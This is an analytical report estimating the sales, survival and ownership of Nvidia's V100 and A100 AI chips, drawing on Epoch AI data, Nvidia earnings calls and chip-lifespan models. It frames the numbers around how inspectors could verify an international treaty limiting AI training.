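# Who Holds the World's Remaining V100 and A100 Fleets

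## The V100, the A100 and what it means to hold them

The V100 and the A100, both designed by the American company Nvidia, are accelerators, which are processors that specialize in the matrix arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia unveiled the V100 in May 2017 (Feldman, 2017, *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU*) and announced on 14 May 2020 that the A100 was in full production and shipping worldwide (Nvidia, 2020). They were the standard chips for serious AI work until Nvidia's H100 arrived in 2022. In its database of notable AI models, the research group Epoch AI counts 85 that used A100s, 68 that used V100s, and 44 that used the third most common chip, Google's TPU v3.

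Both chips remain in service. Tübingen ML Cloud's *V100* (2026), published in July, is a user page about the V100s in a computing cluster at the University of Tübingen. Nvidia is slowly withdrawing support for the V100, the older of the two chips. Version 13 of CUDA, the toolkit programmers use to write for Nvidia hardware, no longer compiles code for it, though programs compiled with earlier versions still run. According to Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support*, the last driver series that works with the V100 will get updates until mid-2028.

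No public register lists who has these chips. This matters to anyone who would have to check compliance with an international limit on AI training, because a government could in principle gather old accelerators as well as new ones.

### The chips and their Chinese variant

The V100 was the first Nvidia chip with tensor cores, small circuits that only multiply and add blocks of numbers. Each first-generation core multiplied two four-by-four grids of 16-bit numbers and added a third grid, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). With 640 of these cores, a V100 reaches a peak of about 125 trillion operations a second (125 teraflops, or TFLOPS). It has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. The A100 reaches 312 TFLOPS at the same precision and has 40 or 80 gigabytes.

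Those are "dense" rates, which are often confused with the higher rates Nvidia also advertises. The A100's data sheet (Nvidia, 2021) also lists a 16-bit rate of 624 TFLOPS, which applies only when at least two of every four values are zero and the chip can skip them. Few training runs meet that condition. Nvidia's advertised 5,000 TFLOPS for a board of eight A100s includes the same doubling, and the board's dense rate is about 2,500.

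The A800 is an A100 with slower connections. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had both a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second and an 8-bit rate of 600 trillion operations a second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia lowered only the link speed, to 400 gigabytes a second, and told Reuters that buyers could not reprogram the chip to exceed the limit (*Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls*, 2022). Sales lasted until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. Because Nvidia did not reduce the chip's arithmetic speed, an A800 counts the same as an A100 in any tally of computing power.

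### Cards and modules

Nvidia sold all of these chips in two physical forms. The first is a card that plugs into a PCI Express slot, the ordinary expansion slot of a server. Nvidia's *Tesla V100 PCIe GPU Accelerator* lists the V100 card's weight as about 1.2 kilograms and shows that it needs one power connector. The card has no fan, so the server has to blow air over it. One technician can move a card in minutes to a server with a free slot and enough power and airflow.

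The other form is a module, which Nvidia calls SXM. It has no slot connector and mounts flat on a special circuit board, typically with seven others, inside a server designed around that board. V100 and A100 modules do not fit each other's boards. A single module is therefore useless without a board of the same generation, so in practice owners move the whole server.

In return, the module's owner gets faster links between chips. Training a large model means splitting the work over many accelerators, which have to exchange results after every step, and slow links leave their arithmetic circuits idle. Nvidia (2020), in its brochure for A100 boards, puts the traffic between any two modules at 600 gigabytes a second, almost ten times what the card slot allows, and describes the result as one giant GPU. A bridge can join two A100 cards at that speed, but data going beyond the pair moves through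 the slot at 64 gigabytes a second. The V100 has the same gap, with 300 gigabytes a second between modules and 32 through the slot, according to the data sheet from Nvidia (2019).

Loose cards are the easiest form to carry off, but they make a poorer training cluster. Eight thousand loose A100 cards and a thousand eight-module servers have the same peak arithmetic throughput on paper. The servers could start on a large training run once networked together. The cards would first need host machines, and would then spend much more of their time waiting for data from one another, though they would serve well for small jobs or for running finished models. A sales record that lists only "A100" doesn't show which form the buyer has.

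### Converting to H100-equivalents

To add up different kinds of chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak arithmetic rate by an H100's. The result depends on which of the H100's rates they use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines the unit by the H100's dense 16-bit rate of 989 trillion floating-point operations a second (TFLOPS). Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, so the H100's 8-bit rate is about 1,978 trillion operations a second.

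Epoch AI, in its data on who owns AI chips, uses the 8-bit rate wherever a chip has one and falls back on the 16-bit rate where it does not. For the A100, which manages 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the sum is

624 ÷ 1,978 = 0.32.

The V100 falls under the exception. Slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021), a supercomputing center at a US national laboratory, list 16 bits as the only precision its tensor cores handle. Epoch's rule therefore sets a V100's 16-bit rate against an H100's 8-bit rate:

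125 ÷ 1,978 = 0.06.

If all the chips are compared at 16 bits, the A100's ratio stays at 0.32 (312 ÷ 989), while the V100's doubles to 0.13 (125 ÷ 989).

| Chip and form | Memory | Peak dense 16-bit rate | Link to other chips | H100-equivalents (H100 at 8 bits) | H100-equivalents (H100 at 16 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 card | 16 or 32 GB | 112 TFLOPS | 32 GB/s | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| V100 module | 16 or 32 GB | 125 TFLOPS | 300 GB/s | 0.06 | 0.13 |
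| V100S card (a later, faster version) | 32 GB | 130 TFLOPS | 32 GB/s | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| A100 card | 40 or 80 GB | 312 TFLOPS | 64 GB/s; 600 GB/s within a bridged pair | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A100 module | 40 or 80 GB | 312 TFLOPS | 600 GB/s | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Both V100 figures are valid, but for different uses. A fair figure for running a finished model in 8-bit arithmetic is 0.06 of an H100, while 0.13 is the better guide for training at 16 bits. The draft treaty's formula gives the higher figure because it multiplies a chip's rate by the bit length of the numbers, which cancels the advantage of shorter ones. A store of 100,000 V100 modules is worth about 6,300 H100s by Epoch's rule and 12,600 by the treaty's.

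The unit also measures only arithmetic performance. An 80-gigabyte A100 has as much memory as an H100, so it may be worth far more than a third of an H100 for a job limited by memory. The treaty draft counts memory separately, partly for this reason. The unit also leaves out link speed, so an A800 counts the same as an A100.

### Owner, operator, tenant, host

"Holding" a chip can mean several things. Suppose a US company buys 800 A100s in a hundred servers and puts them in a data center in Singapore. It pays a local firm to run the machines and rents all of them for a year to a start-up in Jakarta. The US company is the owner, with title to the chips, and the Singaporean firm is the operator. The start-up is the tenant and decides what the chips compute. Singapore is the host country.

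The owner, the operator and the two governments each have a different kind of power over the same hundred servers. The owner can sell them or, when the lease ends, ship them home. The operator can switch them off at any time, and its staff have the keys and the logs. Singapore's authorities can enter the building. US officials need permission to do that, but US courts can give orders to the company. More parties may also be involved, because an A100 can be divided into as many as seven isolated parts, each with its own tenant at the same time. A joint venture may hold title to the servers, or the title may serve as security for a lender.

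Public evidence tends to identify only one of these parties. Epoch credits rented computing power to the cloud company that supplies it, so its data would list the 800 chips under the US firm. It does not track which country chips are in. If the start-up published a paper about a model it had trained on 800 A100s, a careless reader would assume the chips were in Indonesia. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most prominent AI developers, own very little of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI in early 2026. Epoch's "China" category covers companies based in China, not the Chinese state. Those companies' chips are mostly in the country, but they can also rent abroad.

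### Why an inspector would start with owners

A treaty that limits the scale of AI training depends on inspectors knowing where the capable chips are. Tracking new chips looks manageable, because a handful of factories make them and monitors could follow each one from the production line. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this task with supervising chips already under monitoring and with finding existing chips that nobody has declared. It concludes that finding undeclared chips is the task most likely to fail as smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous.

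That search includes V100s and A100s. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a register that would help inspectors, in which states would notify an international body of each advanced AI chip's existence, location, specifications and unique identifier. No such duty existed when Nvidia was selling these two chips. The trade was also much smaller then. In the year before the A100's launch, data-center chips brought Nvidia almost $3 billion, a little over a quarter of its sales, according to Fortune's *Nvidia introduces new graphics chips aimed at speeding A.I. apps* (2020).

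An inspector would have to reconstruct where the chips went. Scher and colleagues would begin with compulsory declarations and check them against sales records for "the previous few years" from chip makers and server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. For a V100, the records may have to go back to 2017. They may also not show who ended up with the chip, since Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which can be a server assembler with no plan to keep the chip.

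Even so, a chip's owner is easier to find than the building that houses it. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owning company, while a catalogue of large data centers gave the location of only 15%. The two figures come from projects with different aims, and the catalogue covered only big sites, so a determined search would narrow the gap. But owners can be asked or compelled to say where their chips are, so it makes sense to begin with ownership.

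Physical searches help with large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, the draw of roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Sites with older chips are easier to find because they use more power for the same work. An A100 module draws up to 400 watts and does a third of the work that an H100 does with 700, so it needs about 1.8 times the electricity for the same arithmetic. A V100 needs 3.4 times, compared at 16 bits. If cooling and other overheads grow in proportion, satellites would reliably find a secret A100 site at around 5,500 H100-equivalents.

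Chips stored in a warehouse draw no power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats idle chips as easy to verify, since accelerators need racks, cooling and networking to work, and an inspector who is shown a pile of them on a table can see that they aren't training anything. This doesn't help the inspector find chips that the owner hasn't disclosed.

### Three routes to control

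A government that wants the use of chips it does not own can requisition them, rent them or consolidate them.

Requisition is the compulsory taking or use of private property under law, usually with compensation. The state may take ownership of the machines or only borrow them. Either way, it needs jurisdiction over the machines' location or their owner, and it has to know whom to serve with the order. In the Singapore example, the host government could seize the servers directly, while the US government would have to act through the US company.

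When the government rents A100s, the chips stay where they are and their ownership doesn't change. The government needs to know only that someone is offering A100s, not who else owns them. It can also rent through a contractor, which makes renting the least conspicuous of the three options. The weakness is that the operator still controls the machines, so it can see how heavily they are running and can cut off the government's access.

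Consolidation means bringing scattered chips under one controller, either by moving them to the same site or by using software to schedule them together where they are. It may follow a requisition, since a state that had seized V100 cards from a hundred universities would have many separate machines but no cluster. Scheduling the chips in place is faster and less conspicuous than moving them, but connections between cities are far slower than those on a server board, so such a pool suits many separate jobs better than one large training run. Consolidation can also happen with the owners' consent. Scher and colleagues propose letting companies keep title to their chips and continue using them for permitted work, provided the machines are in monitored buildings, and suggest offering cheap electricity to encourage companies to move them.

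## How many were sold and how many survive

Nvidia does not publish unit sales of either chip, a practice that The Next Platform, a trade publication on data-center hardware, complained about in 2024. Sales therefore have to be estimated from Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI has done this twice, in early 2025 and in January 2026. For 2022, the A100's best year, its earlier estimate is more than double the later one.

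### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the 2026 estimate, which is part of Epoch's dataset of AI chip sales and is called the sales model below. Every quarter, Nvidia reports its data-center revenue and how much of it came from "compute", which covers accelerators and the boards and servers sold with them but not most networking gear. Epoch assumes that 95 to 99% of compute revenue comes from hardware, and the rest from software and cloud services. It then splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly by following what Nvidia's managers told investors. By January 2023, for instance, they were reporting much higher revenue from the H100 than from the A100. Epoch divides each model's revenue by its average price to estimate how many chips were sold.

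Take the twelve months from February 2022 to January 2023. Nvidia earned $11.3 billion from compute, or about $11.0 billion without the software and cloud services. Epoch's quarterly figures imply about 57,000 H100s in that period, worth some $1.7 billion at $30,000 each. That leaves $9.3 billion for A100s and A800s. Epoch assumes a price between $10,000 and $15,000, a range whose geometric mean is about $12,200, and at that price

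$9.3 billion ÷ $12,200 ≈ 760,000 chips.

At $10,000 each the answer would be 930,000, and at $15,000 it would be 620,000.

The evidence for those prices is thin. Press and analyst reports in 2023 put an A100 on its own at about $10,000, and the *Financial Times* gave the same figure for the A800. Nvidia's own eight-chip server listed at $199,000 in 2020, or about $25,000 a chip, but that includes the rest of the machine and ignores bulk discounts. Epoch put the top of its range at $15,000 partly because Nvidia sold some chips inside complete servers. The price the final customer pays also differs from what Nvidia receives, and The Next Platform found it very hard to work out what Nvidia charges server makers such as Dell. If server makers paid less than $10,000 for an A100, Epoch's count is too low.

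The A800 figure is also weak because Nvidia did not report the chip's revenue separately. China accounted for 19% of data-center sales in the relevant period, and Epoch attributes about a fifth of revenue to the A800 and the H800, the equivalent variant of the H100.

The quarterly table from Epoch AI adds up as follows. The ranges are sums of the 5th and 95th percentiles for each quarter.

| Period | A100s | A800s |
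|---|---|---|
| February to December 2022 | 702,000 (539,000 to 912,000) | 28,000 (21,000 to 37,000) |
| 2023 | 193,000 (149,000 to 252,000) | 93,000 (71,000 to 121,000) |
| Total | 896,000 (688,000 to 1,164,000) | 121,000 (93,000 to 158,000) |

Together that is about 1.02 million chips, with a range from 0.78 to 1.32 million. The range comes from adding up the quarterly percentiles, which is a fair approximation here because a wrong price would push every quarter's estimate the same way. If the quarterly errors were independent, this method would exaggerate the uncertainty. A100 sales peaked at 226,000 in the second quarter of 2022 and fell to 15,000 by the last quarter of 2023, and the table shows none after that.

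Epoch's method can be checked against Nvidia's own figures for later chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, within about 15% in each case. Epoch cites no such disclosure for the A100.

The table also has no V100s, and no A100s from before February 2022, which excludes the A100's first 20 months on the market. Epoch left out the earlier years because it expects chips to last three to six years, and because sales have grown so fast that old chips add little to the world's total. Those reasons are sensible for measuring total AI computing power, but the omissions make the table incomplete as a count of old chips.

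### Scaling up from known clusters

Epoch AI's earlier model, the cluster model, goes back to 2017. It starts from a list of publicly known AI clusters, which shows how many chips of each type went into service each month. Epoch multiplies those numbers by estimated prices and compares the result with Nvidia's data-center revenue, shifted by three months to allow time for installation. The known clusters account for only about 20% of the spending, so Epoch assumes the unknown ones contain the same mix of chips and scales up the whole list until the spending matches the revenue.

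For example, suppose the known clusters that opened in one quarter held 20,000 A100s. At an assumed $7,000 each, those chips would total $140 million. If Nvidia earned $700 million from accelerators that quarter, five times as much, the scaling factor would be 5 and the model's estimate would be 100,000 A100s entering service. If Epoch had assumed $10,000 per chip, known spending would be $200 million, the scaling factor would be 3.5 and the estimate would be 70,000.

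Epoch publishes the results as peak 16-bit operations a second for each generation of chip. At the end of 2024 Volta, the V100's generation, stood at 8.1 × 10¹⁹ and Ampere, the A100's, at 8.2 × 10²⁰. If every Volta chip was a V100 and every Ampere chip an A100, these convert to

(8.1 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 650,000 V100s

(8.2 × 10²⁰) ÷ (3.12 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.6 million A100s.

Neither is a sales total. Epoch removes a cluster's chips once it learns that the owner has replaced them. It says it also subtracts hardware failures, but these are hard to find in the published series. The total for Pascal, the generation before Volta, is the same in late 2024 as in late 2018, and Volta's does not change after the summer of 2023. Epoch assumes that chips last five years on average, so most of the Pascal chips should have been subtracted by late 2024. The 650,000 therefore looks more like a count of V100s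 that no owner is known to have replaced than a count of V100s that still work. The closest figure to a sales total for the V100 is 880,000, converted from Volta's highest total of 1.1 × 10²⁰ in 2021 and 2022.

### Why the models disagree

Both models cover 2022, so it is the fairest year to compare them. The cluster model adds about 1.7 million A100s between spring 2022 and spring 2023, which corresponds to sales in calendar 2022 given the three-month shift. The sales model has about 730,000 A100s and A800s for that year, starting in February.

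Most of the gap comes from prices. In the cluster model, a chip's price falls 30% a year from its launch level. An A100 that cost $10,000 in mid-2020 would count as $4,900 in mid-2022 and $3,400 in mid-2023, whereas in the sales model it stays at $10,000 to $15,000 throughout 2022 and 2023. At a lower assumed price, the same revenue represents more chips. Epoch chose 30% because A100s and H100s seemed to sell for about half their original price two years after release. This doesn't fit the reports of $10,000 A100s in 2023.

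It doesn't fit Nvidia's accounts either. Even if Nvidia had sold nothing but A100s in the year to January 2023, $11.3 billion over 1.7 million chips comes to less than $6,700 each, a third below the lowest price in Epoch's range. Epoch tried other rates of decline, from 10 to 40% a year, and its total for all Nvidia chips stayed between 3 and 5 × 10²¹ operations a second. But by then most of that total was H100-generation hardware, which was too new for the rate to make much difference. The rate matters more for the A100, which was already about two years old in its best year.

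Second-hand chips add to the excess, because the model can count used A100s as new purchases when someone installs them in a new cluster. Epoch estimates that such chips make up less than a twelfth of Nvidia's installed computing power at any time, since the total grew 2.3-fold a year and owners might keep a chip for three years before selling it (2.3³ is about 12). At the end of 2024, a twelfth would have been about 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or nearly 40% of the Ampere total, and the chips people resell are mostly old ones.

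Companies use Nvidia's cheaper data-center GPUs, such as the T4 and the A40, for running finished models, encoding video and similar jobs. Both models wrongly attribute revenue from these GPUs to flagship chips. This happens in the cluster model because Epoch's list focuses on very large clusters, and in the sales model because Epoch rounds to zero the sales of any GPU it doesn't list. The error matters because Nvidia seems to have sold a great many of these cheaper GPUs.

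The best historical evidence is a model by Aaron Rakers, an analyst at Wells Fargo, who estimated shipments of data-center GPUs back to 2015 because the usual market research was incomplete. The Next Platform tried to split his figures by type and concluded that flagships dominated revenue even though most of the units sold were cheaper devices. It estimated that flagships made up around a quarter of units in 2022, but called that figure "our wild guess".

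Another count makes the guess look reasonable. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023, almost a million more than in 2022, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023*. That puts 2022 shipments at about 2.8 million. A quarter of that is 700,000, close to the 770,000 flagships (A100s, A800s and the first H100s) in Epoch's sales model. The cluster model's 1.7 million A100s would be 60% of those shipments.

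The sales model is therefore the better guide to 2022, though it is probably somewhat high as well, because it counts revenue from the other 2.1 million GPUs as A100 revenue. Even at $1,500 each, the lowest price The Next Platform expected for such devices, those GPUs would have brought in more than $3 billion, enough to inflate the model's estimate by about 260,000 A100s.

### A middle figure

Only the cluster model has numbers for 2020 and 2021. They are also its least distorted ones for the A100, because the assumed price had only had a year or so to fall. At the end of 2021 the Ampere total was 2.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, or 705,000 A100s. Joining the two models at that point gives

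705,000 + 1,017,000 ≈ 1.7 million A100s and A800s sold.

This estimate was calculated for this report, and Epoch has published no such figure. It could be too high or too low. The cluster model counts chips about three months after they are sold, so its total for the end of 2021 excludes some that Nvidia had already sold. Using the next quarter's total would raise the estimate to 2.0 million. But if the model overstates 2020 and 2021 by as much as it overstates 2022, the estimate drops to 1.3 million.

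The V100 estimate can't be combined with another model, and its total of 880,000 is better treated as a ceiling. About 320,000 of those chips correspond to sales in 2019. The Next Platform puts the V100's launch price at around $10,000, so the 2019 chips would be worth $3.2 billion at that price. Nvidia's whole data-center business brought in almost $3 billion in the year before the A100's launch, and some of that came from cheaper GPUs. Large buyers may have paid less than the launch price, so the count could still be about right.

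### How many still work

The sales model does not subtract retired chips. Epoch AI explains that retirements barely affect a total that grows so fast, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. The cluster model does account for failures, so it can be used to estimate how many chips survive. It assumes that chip lifespans are normally distributed, with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. Epoch also tried means of three and nine years.

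The probability that a chip of age *t* still works, if the average life is *m* years, is

P = 1 − Φ((*t* − *m*) ÷ 1.5),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. An A100 bought in mid-2022 is about 4.5 years old in December 2026. With a five-year average life, the term in brackets is −0.33 and the probability is 0.63. A V100 bought in mid-2019 is about 7.5 years old, so the term is 1.67 and the probability 0.05.

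| Average life | A100 bought mid-2022 | V100 bought mid-2019 | A100s and A800s still working, of 1.7 million | V100s still working, of 880,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.16 | 0.001 | 260,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 years | 0.63 | 0.05 | 940,000 | 80,000 |
| 9 years | 0.999 | 0.84 | 1.7 million | 730,000 |

The last two columns apply the formula to each quarter's purchases separately, so they differ a little from the probabilities multiplied by the totals. The number of surviving V100s changes by a factor of almost 150 between the top and bottom rows, which is far larger than any uncertainty about sales.

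How good, then, is the evidence for these averages? The three-year and nine-year figures come from two studies that Epoch cites. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) followed 18,688 GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer, for six years and found one failure for every 2.9 years of running time per GPU. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) described the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, in which GPU problems caused 268 interruptions over 54 days. The sum is

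16,384 × 54 days ÷ 268 ≈ 3,300 days, or about 9 years.

Epoch's five years is the rounded geometric mean of the two.

Both studies measured the average running time between failures, not lifespan. Meta's chips were new, and 54 days of data cannot show what happens to a chip in its seventh year. By the same method, a two-month count of deaths among twenty-year-olds would put human life expectancy at many centuries. Some of the failures were also not permanent, since some GPU errors go away after a restart, so Epoch treats both figures as lower bounds on how long a chip lasts. Neither study included V100s or A100s, so applying the figures to them means assuming that they age like an older or newer generation.

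The bell curve is an assumption too. It implies that very few chips fail when young and that most of them fail within a few years of one another. Suppose instead that chips fail at a constant rate whatever their age, which is how engineers often model random faults. The survival probability is then e^(−*t*/*m*), and the results look quite different:

| Average life | A100 bought mid-2022, constant failure rate | V100 bought mid-2019, constant failure rate |
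|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 5 years | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 9 years | 0.61 | 0.43 |

If the average lifespan is five years, changing the survival curve raises the chance that a V100 from 2019 still works today from 5% to 22%, and lowers the chance for an A100 from 63% to 41%. The failure data can't be used to determine which curve is right, because that would take records of the same chips from installation to old age.

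A three-year average life is the hardest of the three to believe. Under the bell curve, it would leave about 5,000 working V100s, yet universities still offer the chip to their researchers and Nvidia plans to support it with driver updates until 2028. Since the failure studies give lower bounds, the truth more likely lies between the five-year and nine-year rows, which give 0.9 to 1.7 million A100s and A800s. The V100 range is too wide to narrow down this way.

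These estimates cover chips in working order, including some that are not in use. Owners often replace accelerators because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A cloud company's retirement notice, for example, means that the company will stop renting out the chips, which may still be used elsewhere.

### A small share of a fast-growing total

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, but updating that total gives a little over 20 million for the end of 2025. Epoch's quarterly table reaches 16.5 million by September 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a later correction to one of Amazon's chips, from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, which lowers that figure by roughly 0.6 million H100-equivalents. For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the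 Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total, so all the companies together shipped about 4.5 million.

Computing capacity has grown quickly since then. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it rose 2.6-fold in a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extrapolating either rate from the end of 2025 gives a world total of 50 to 55 million H100-equivalents in December 2026, though a slowdown in chip deliveries would lower that figure.

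The 940,000 surviving A100s and A800s, at 0.32 of an H100 each, amount to 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.6% of the world total. If all 1.7 million still work, the share is about 1%. The V100s add less than 0.1%, even if they last nine years on average. In the cluster model, Ampere chips fell from 87% of Nvidia's installed computing power at the end of 2022 to 21% at the end of 2024. The 21% figure is probably too high for the reasons above.

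The share has shrunk because the supply of other chips has grown. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs (You, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*). That is almost four times the computing power of all the A100s and A800s Nvidia ever sold.

A treaty inspector would care about the absolute amount as well as the share, and 300,000 H100-equivalents is still a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. It also estimates that a developer with a million could do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Anyone who gathered all the surviving A100s would have, on paper, about three-quarters of the computing power that OpenAI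 used at the end of 2024.

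## Which companies bought them

Nvidia has never published a list of A100 buyers. The closest public substitute is Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset, which divides Epoch's estimates of Nvidia's sales among the largest customers. Five American companies account for a little over half. However, the evidence for that split comes mostly from 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia was selling H100s. Nvidia's statements to investors in the V100 and A100 years suggest that the five bought a somewhat smaller share of the older chips.

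### How Epoch splits the sales

Nvidia often tells investors what share of its data-center revenue came from its largest customers as a group. In the quarter ending in January 2025, "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half. Epoch AI takes that phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and "hyperscalers" to mean those four plus Meta, which has no cloud business. The shares Epoch assumes for each company have to add up to roughly the total Nvidia gave.

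Many of Nvidia's direct customers are server makers, so Nvidia has to estimate its sales to the companies that buy through them. According to its annual report from January 2026, it bases these estimates on purchase orders, product specifications, internal sales data and other sources. If Nvidia still has those records for 2017 to 2022, they would be a better guide to who bought V100s and A100s than anything now public.

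Epoch divides the total between companies using estimates from Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, and Omdia estimated how many Nvidia AI chips each company bought in 2024. Epoch converts Omdia's counts into revenue shares, averages them with Bloomberg's and rounds the results. It then divides by 0.88, because data-center products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 and Epoch assumes that hyperscalers bought only those products. Microsoft's 19% of total revenue becomes 21.6% of data-center revenue, which Epoch gives as 21%. Epoch bases Oracle's 5% only on Omdia's estimate.

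| Company | Share of Nvidia's total revenue (Bloomberg) | Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of data-center revenue through 2024 (Epoch) | Implied A100 purchases, February 2022 to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 188,000 |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 99,000 |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 72,000 |
| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 72,000 |
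| Oracle | no estimate | 125,000 | 5% | 45,000 |

The last column multiplies Epoch's shares by the 896,000 A100s in its sales model. The result should be slightly higher, because hyperscalers get discounts and so receive more chips for each dollar. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, Epoch multiplies their chip counts by

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*).

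With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10%, that adds 3 to 6%.

Epoch's assumed shares of Nvidia's revenue can be checked against capital spending, at least for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. Epoch multiplies each company's share by Nvidia's revenue and compares the result with the company's total spending on land, buildings and equipment. With shares of 21% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta, purchases from Nvidia rise to about 30% of the two companies' capital spending in 2024, which is believable during an AI building boom. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia purchases would have fallen as a proportion of its capital spending even though that spending was growing rapidly, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%. The check works badly for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on chips of their own design, and is of little use for 2022, when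 Nvidia's chips were a much smaller part of the budget.

### Carrying the shares back in time

Epoch's total for 2024 closely matches Nvidia's own figures. Nvidia has since regrouped its past revenue and now reports a "Hyperscale" line, which it defines as the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies (Nvidia, 2026). For the year to January 2025, that line was $59.9 billion out of $115.2 billion, or 52%. Epoch's five companies add up to 53%.

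The split between companies is less certain for 2023 than for 2024. Epoch applies the 2024 shares to 2023 with wider error margins, and estimates that Microsoft bought about twice as much as Meta. Omdia's estimates for 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia AI and HPC GPU sales reportedly approached half a million units*, gave the two companies as many as 150,000 H100s each. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for 2022 to mid-2024, is consistent with either split, since it attributed 12 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft and 7.5 to 15% to Meta.

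The ownership dataset, like the sales model, begins in 2022, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its coverage is weaker before 2023. The 2024 shares are therefore only a proxy for who bought V100s and early A100s.

### What Nvidia told investors at the time

Nvidia's managers described their customers on every quarterly call, but they often changed the categories and rarely gave exact numbers. The table lists their statements next to the closest grouping of Epoch's shares.

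| Period | Flagship chip | Nvidia's description of data-center revenue | Epoch's 2024 shares for the nearest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 to January 2020 | V100 | Hyperscalers slightly below 50% | 53% (five hyperscalers) |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | A100 | "Vertical industries" well over 50% | 47% (everyone except the five) |
| February 2022 to January 2023 | A100, then H100 | Cloud providers about 40% | 42% (Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle) |
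| November 2023 to January 2024 | H100 | Large cloud providers more than half | 42% (the same four) |

Every major cloud provider and server maker had chosen the V100 by spring 2018, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q1 2019 Earnings Call*. (Nvidia's fiscal year 2019 ended in January 2019.) That quarter, enterprise demand more than made up for the end of deliveries to big supercomputers such as the US Department of Energy's Summit.

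The figure for early 2020 comes from Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, who put hyperscalers at "a little tad bit below 50 percent" of sales. The Next Platform's *The Datacenter Has An Appetite For GPU Compute* puts that at about $465 million for the quarter. Sales of both the V100 and the much cheaper T4 set records that quarter. Cloud companies were buying T4s in bulk, and Amazon had just put them in all its regions. Some of the $465 million therefore went on T4s, and the hyperscalers' share of V100s may have been lower than their share of revenue. Nvidia also didn't name the companies it counted as hyperscalers. If it included Chinese ones such as Alibaba, the American five's share was lower still.

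A year later, with the A100 on sale, Nvidia's data-center revenue had shifted further from the hyperscalers. Kress said in Nvidia's *NVDA Q4 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) that vertical industries, Nvidia's term for customers grouped by line of business, made up "well over 50%" of data-center revenue. Supercomputing, financial services, higher education and consumer internet were particularly strong. Jensen Huang added that industrial customers had become larger than hyperscale for the first time. CRN's *Nvidia CEO* reported this as industrial sales growing faster, a weaker claim, but Kress's figure supports Huang's.

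That figure includes networking equipment as well as chips, because Nvidia had bought the networking company Mellanox the year before. Some of the "consumer internet" firms counted in the vertical total also run large data centers, so part of that total may belong to companies that an outsider would call hyperscalers.

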